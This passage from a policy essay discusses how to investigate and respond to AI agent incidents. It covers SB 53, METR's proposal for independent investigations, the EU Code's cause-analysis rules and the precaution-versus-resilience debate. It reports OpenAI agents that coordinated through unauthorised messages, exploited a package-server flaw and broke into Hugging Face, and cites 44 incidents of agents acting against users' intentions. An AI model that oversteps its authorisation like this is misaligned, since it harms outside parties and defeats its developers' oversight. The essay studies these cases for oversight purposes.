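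Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as "structured transparency", meant to collect evidence for later rules without halting the technology. This approach suits a problem nobody yet understands, if the reports contain the right facts. For groups of agents, these would include how many instances were running, whether they could reach one another, what tools they had, how much computation they used and how long it took someone to stop them. Researchers currently have one well-documented case. If developers also reported these facts for near misses, researchers could start to estimate how the risk changes with the size of a group.

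### Finding the cause

METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 already listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

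An investigation of this kind would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether instances worked together, and then look for the cause. METR suggests asking whether a particular training run rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, which is the question most relevant to unknown capabilities.

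To answer these questions, investigators would need much more than a company's report. They would need to run the models themselves, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they could train a version of the model without some of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, so it suggests a shorter one first to establish the basic facts.

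The EU Code also requires an analysis of the cause, but the developer carries it out and has until 60 days after resolving the incident to submit the final version. A developer knows its own systems best, but it also has an interest in finding a cause that it can fix quickly. If the unauthorised messages grew out of training agents to work together, as OpenAI believes, the company may have to change a method it uses to make its models more useful. An outside investigator would find it easier to recommend that change.

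### Slowing down or preparing for damage

Measurement, permission and reporting all miss some unexpected capabilities. Developers can also slow down, running larger groups of AI systems or training stronger models only when safeguards have caught up. OpenAI now includes "pacing capabilities when needed" in its plans. The EU Code refers to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. It also tells developers to take the growth of AI into account when they look for risks.

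Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society greatly. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, nearly 40 years after the first central generating station. They expect similar delays with AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore recommend resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, and research to reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

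Resilience is useful against unknown abilities because it does not depend on identifying the cause of a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. The crash led to new circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far too quickly, whether the cause is a faulty program, a panic or something nobody has thought of. A limit on how much money or network traffic a group of agents can use would work the same way.

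The July attack supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of AI to come mainly from deployment, and they think people will have time to respond because organisations adopt new technology slowly. OpenAI's agents caused harm within days during an internal test, before anyone had adopted the model, which is strong evidence against relying on slow adoption. But Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Ordinary defences at the company under attack worked sooner than the developer's oversight, which supports the case for resilience.

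A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that a larger group of agents has a dangerous ability, D the damage if nobody is ready, s the share of that damage that a delay would prevent, and C the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × s × D > C

Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a possible $100 billion in damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent should wait, and someone who thinks it is 0.5 per cent should not, even if they agree about everything else. There is almost no evidence to settle which of them is right about an ability that nobody has named. Tests and incident reports would help, and both sides want more of them.

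Acting too early has drawbacks. Patients wait longer for treatments that AI might have helped to find, and less careful developers may overtake those that stop. A legislature may also base its rules on the wrong quantity, as with the thresholds for training compute, and such rules are slow to change. Repeated false alarms could make people ignore a real one. The main danger of acting too late is that some harm cannot be undone. There may also be very little time to react, because a company can run many more copies of a system without developing anything new.

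When there is this much uncertainty, the best measures are ones that developers can easily reverse. Raising the number of agents in stages can stop a group from growing before it does serious damage, and delays a company by some days or weeks if the fear was unfounded. An unnecessary ban on training stronger models would do far more harm than that delay, so a ban needs much better evidence. The case for precaution is therefore stronger for the number of copies than for AI research as a whole.

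High running costs may also delay the spread of human-level systems, even if developers don't plan it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord suggests that the first such systems might cost $10,000 an hour to run instead of $1, if developers reach that level by using 10,000 times as much inference. Researchers would then have time to study them before they became common. If running costs fall tenfold a year, as Forethought estimated, the price would reach $1 in about four years. But a developer could still afford to run thousands of copies on one problem it cared about. The July attack also suggests that dangerous abilities can appear before systems reach human level.

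Neither OpenAI nor a regulator can make everyone pause. OpenAI expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon, including open-source ones, which anybody with enough chips can copy. Fixing the systems that agents might attack protects against all of these models. In early July, for example, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package server its agents had exploited, about one of the flaws they had used. Once a company like JFrog fixes such a flaw and its customers install the update, other agents can't exploit it either.
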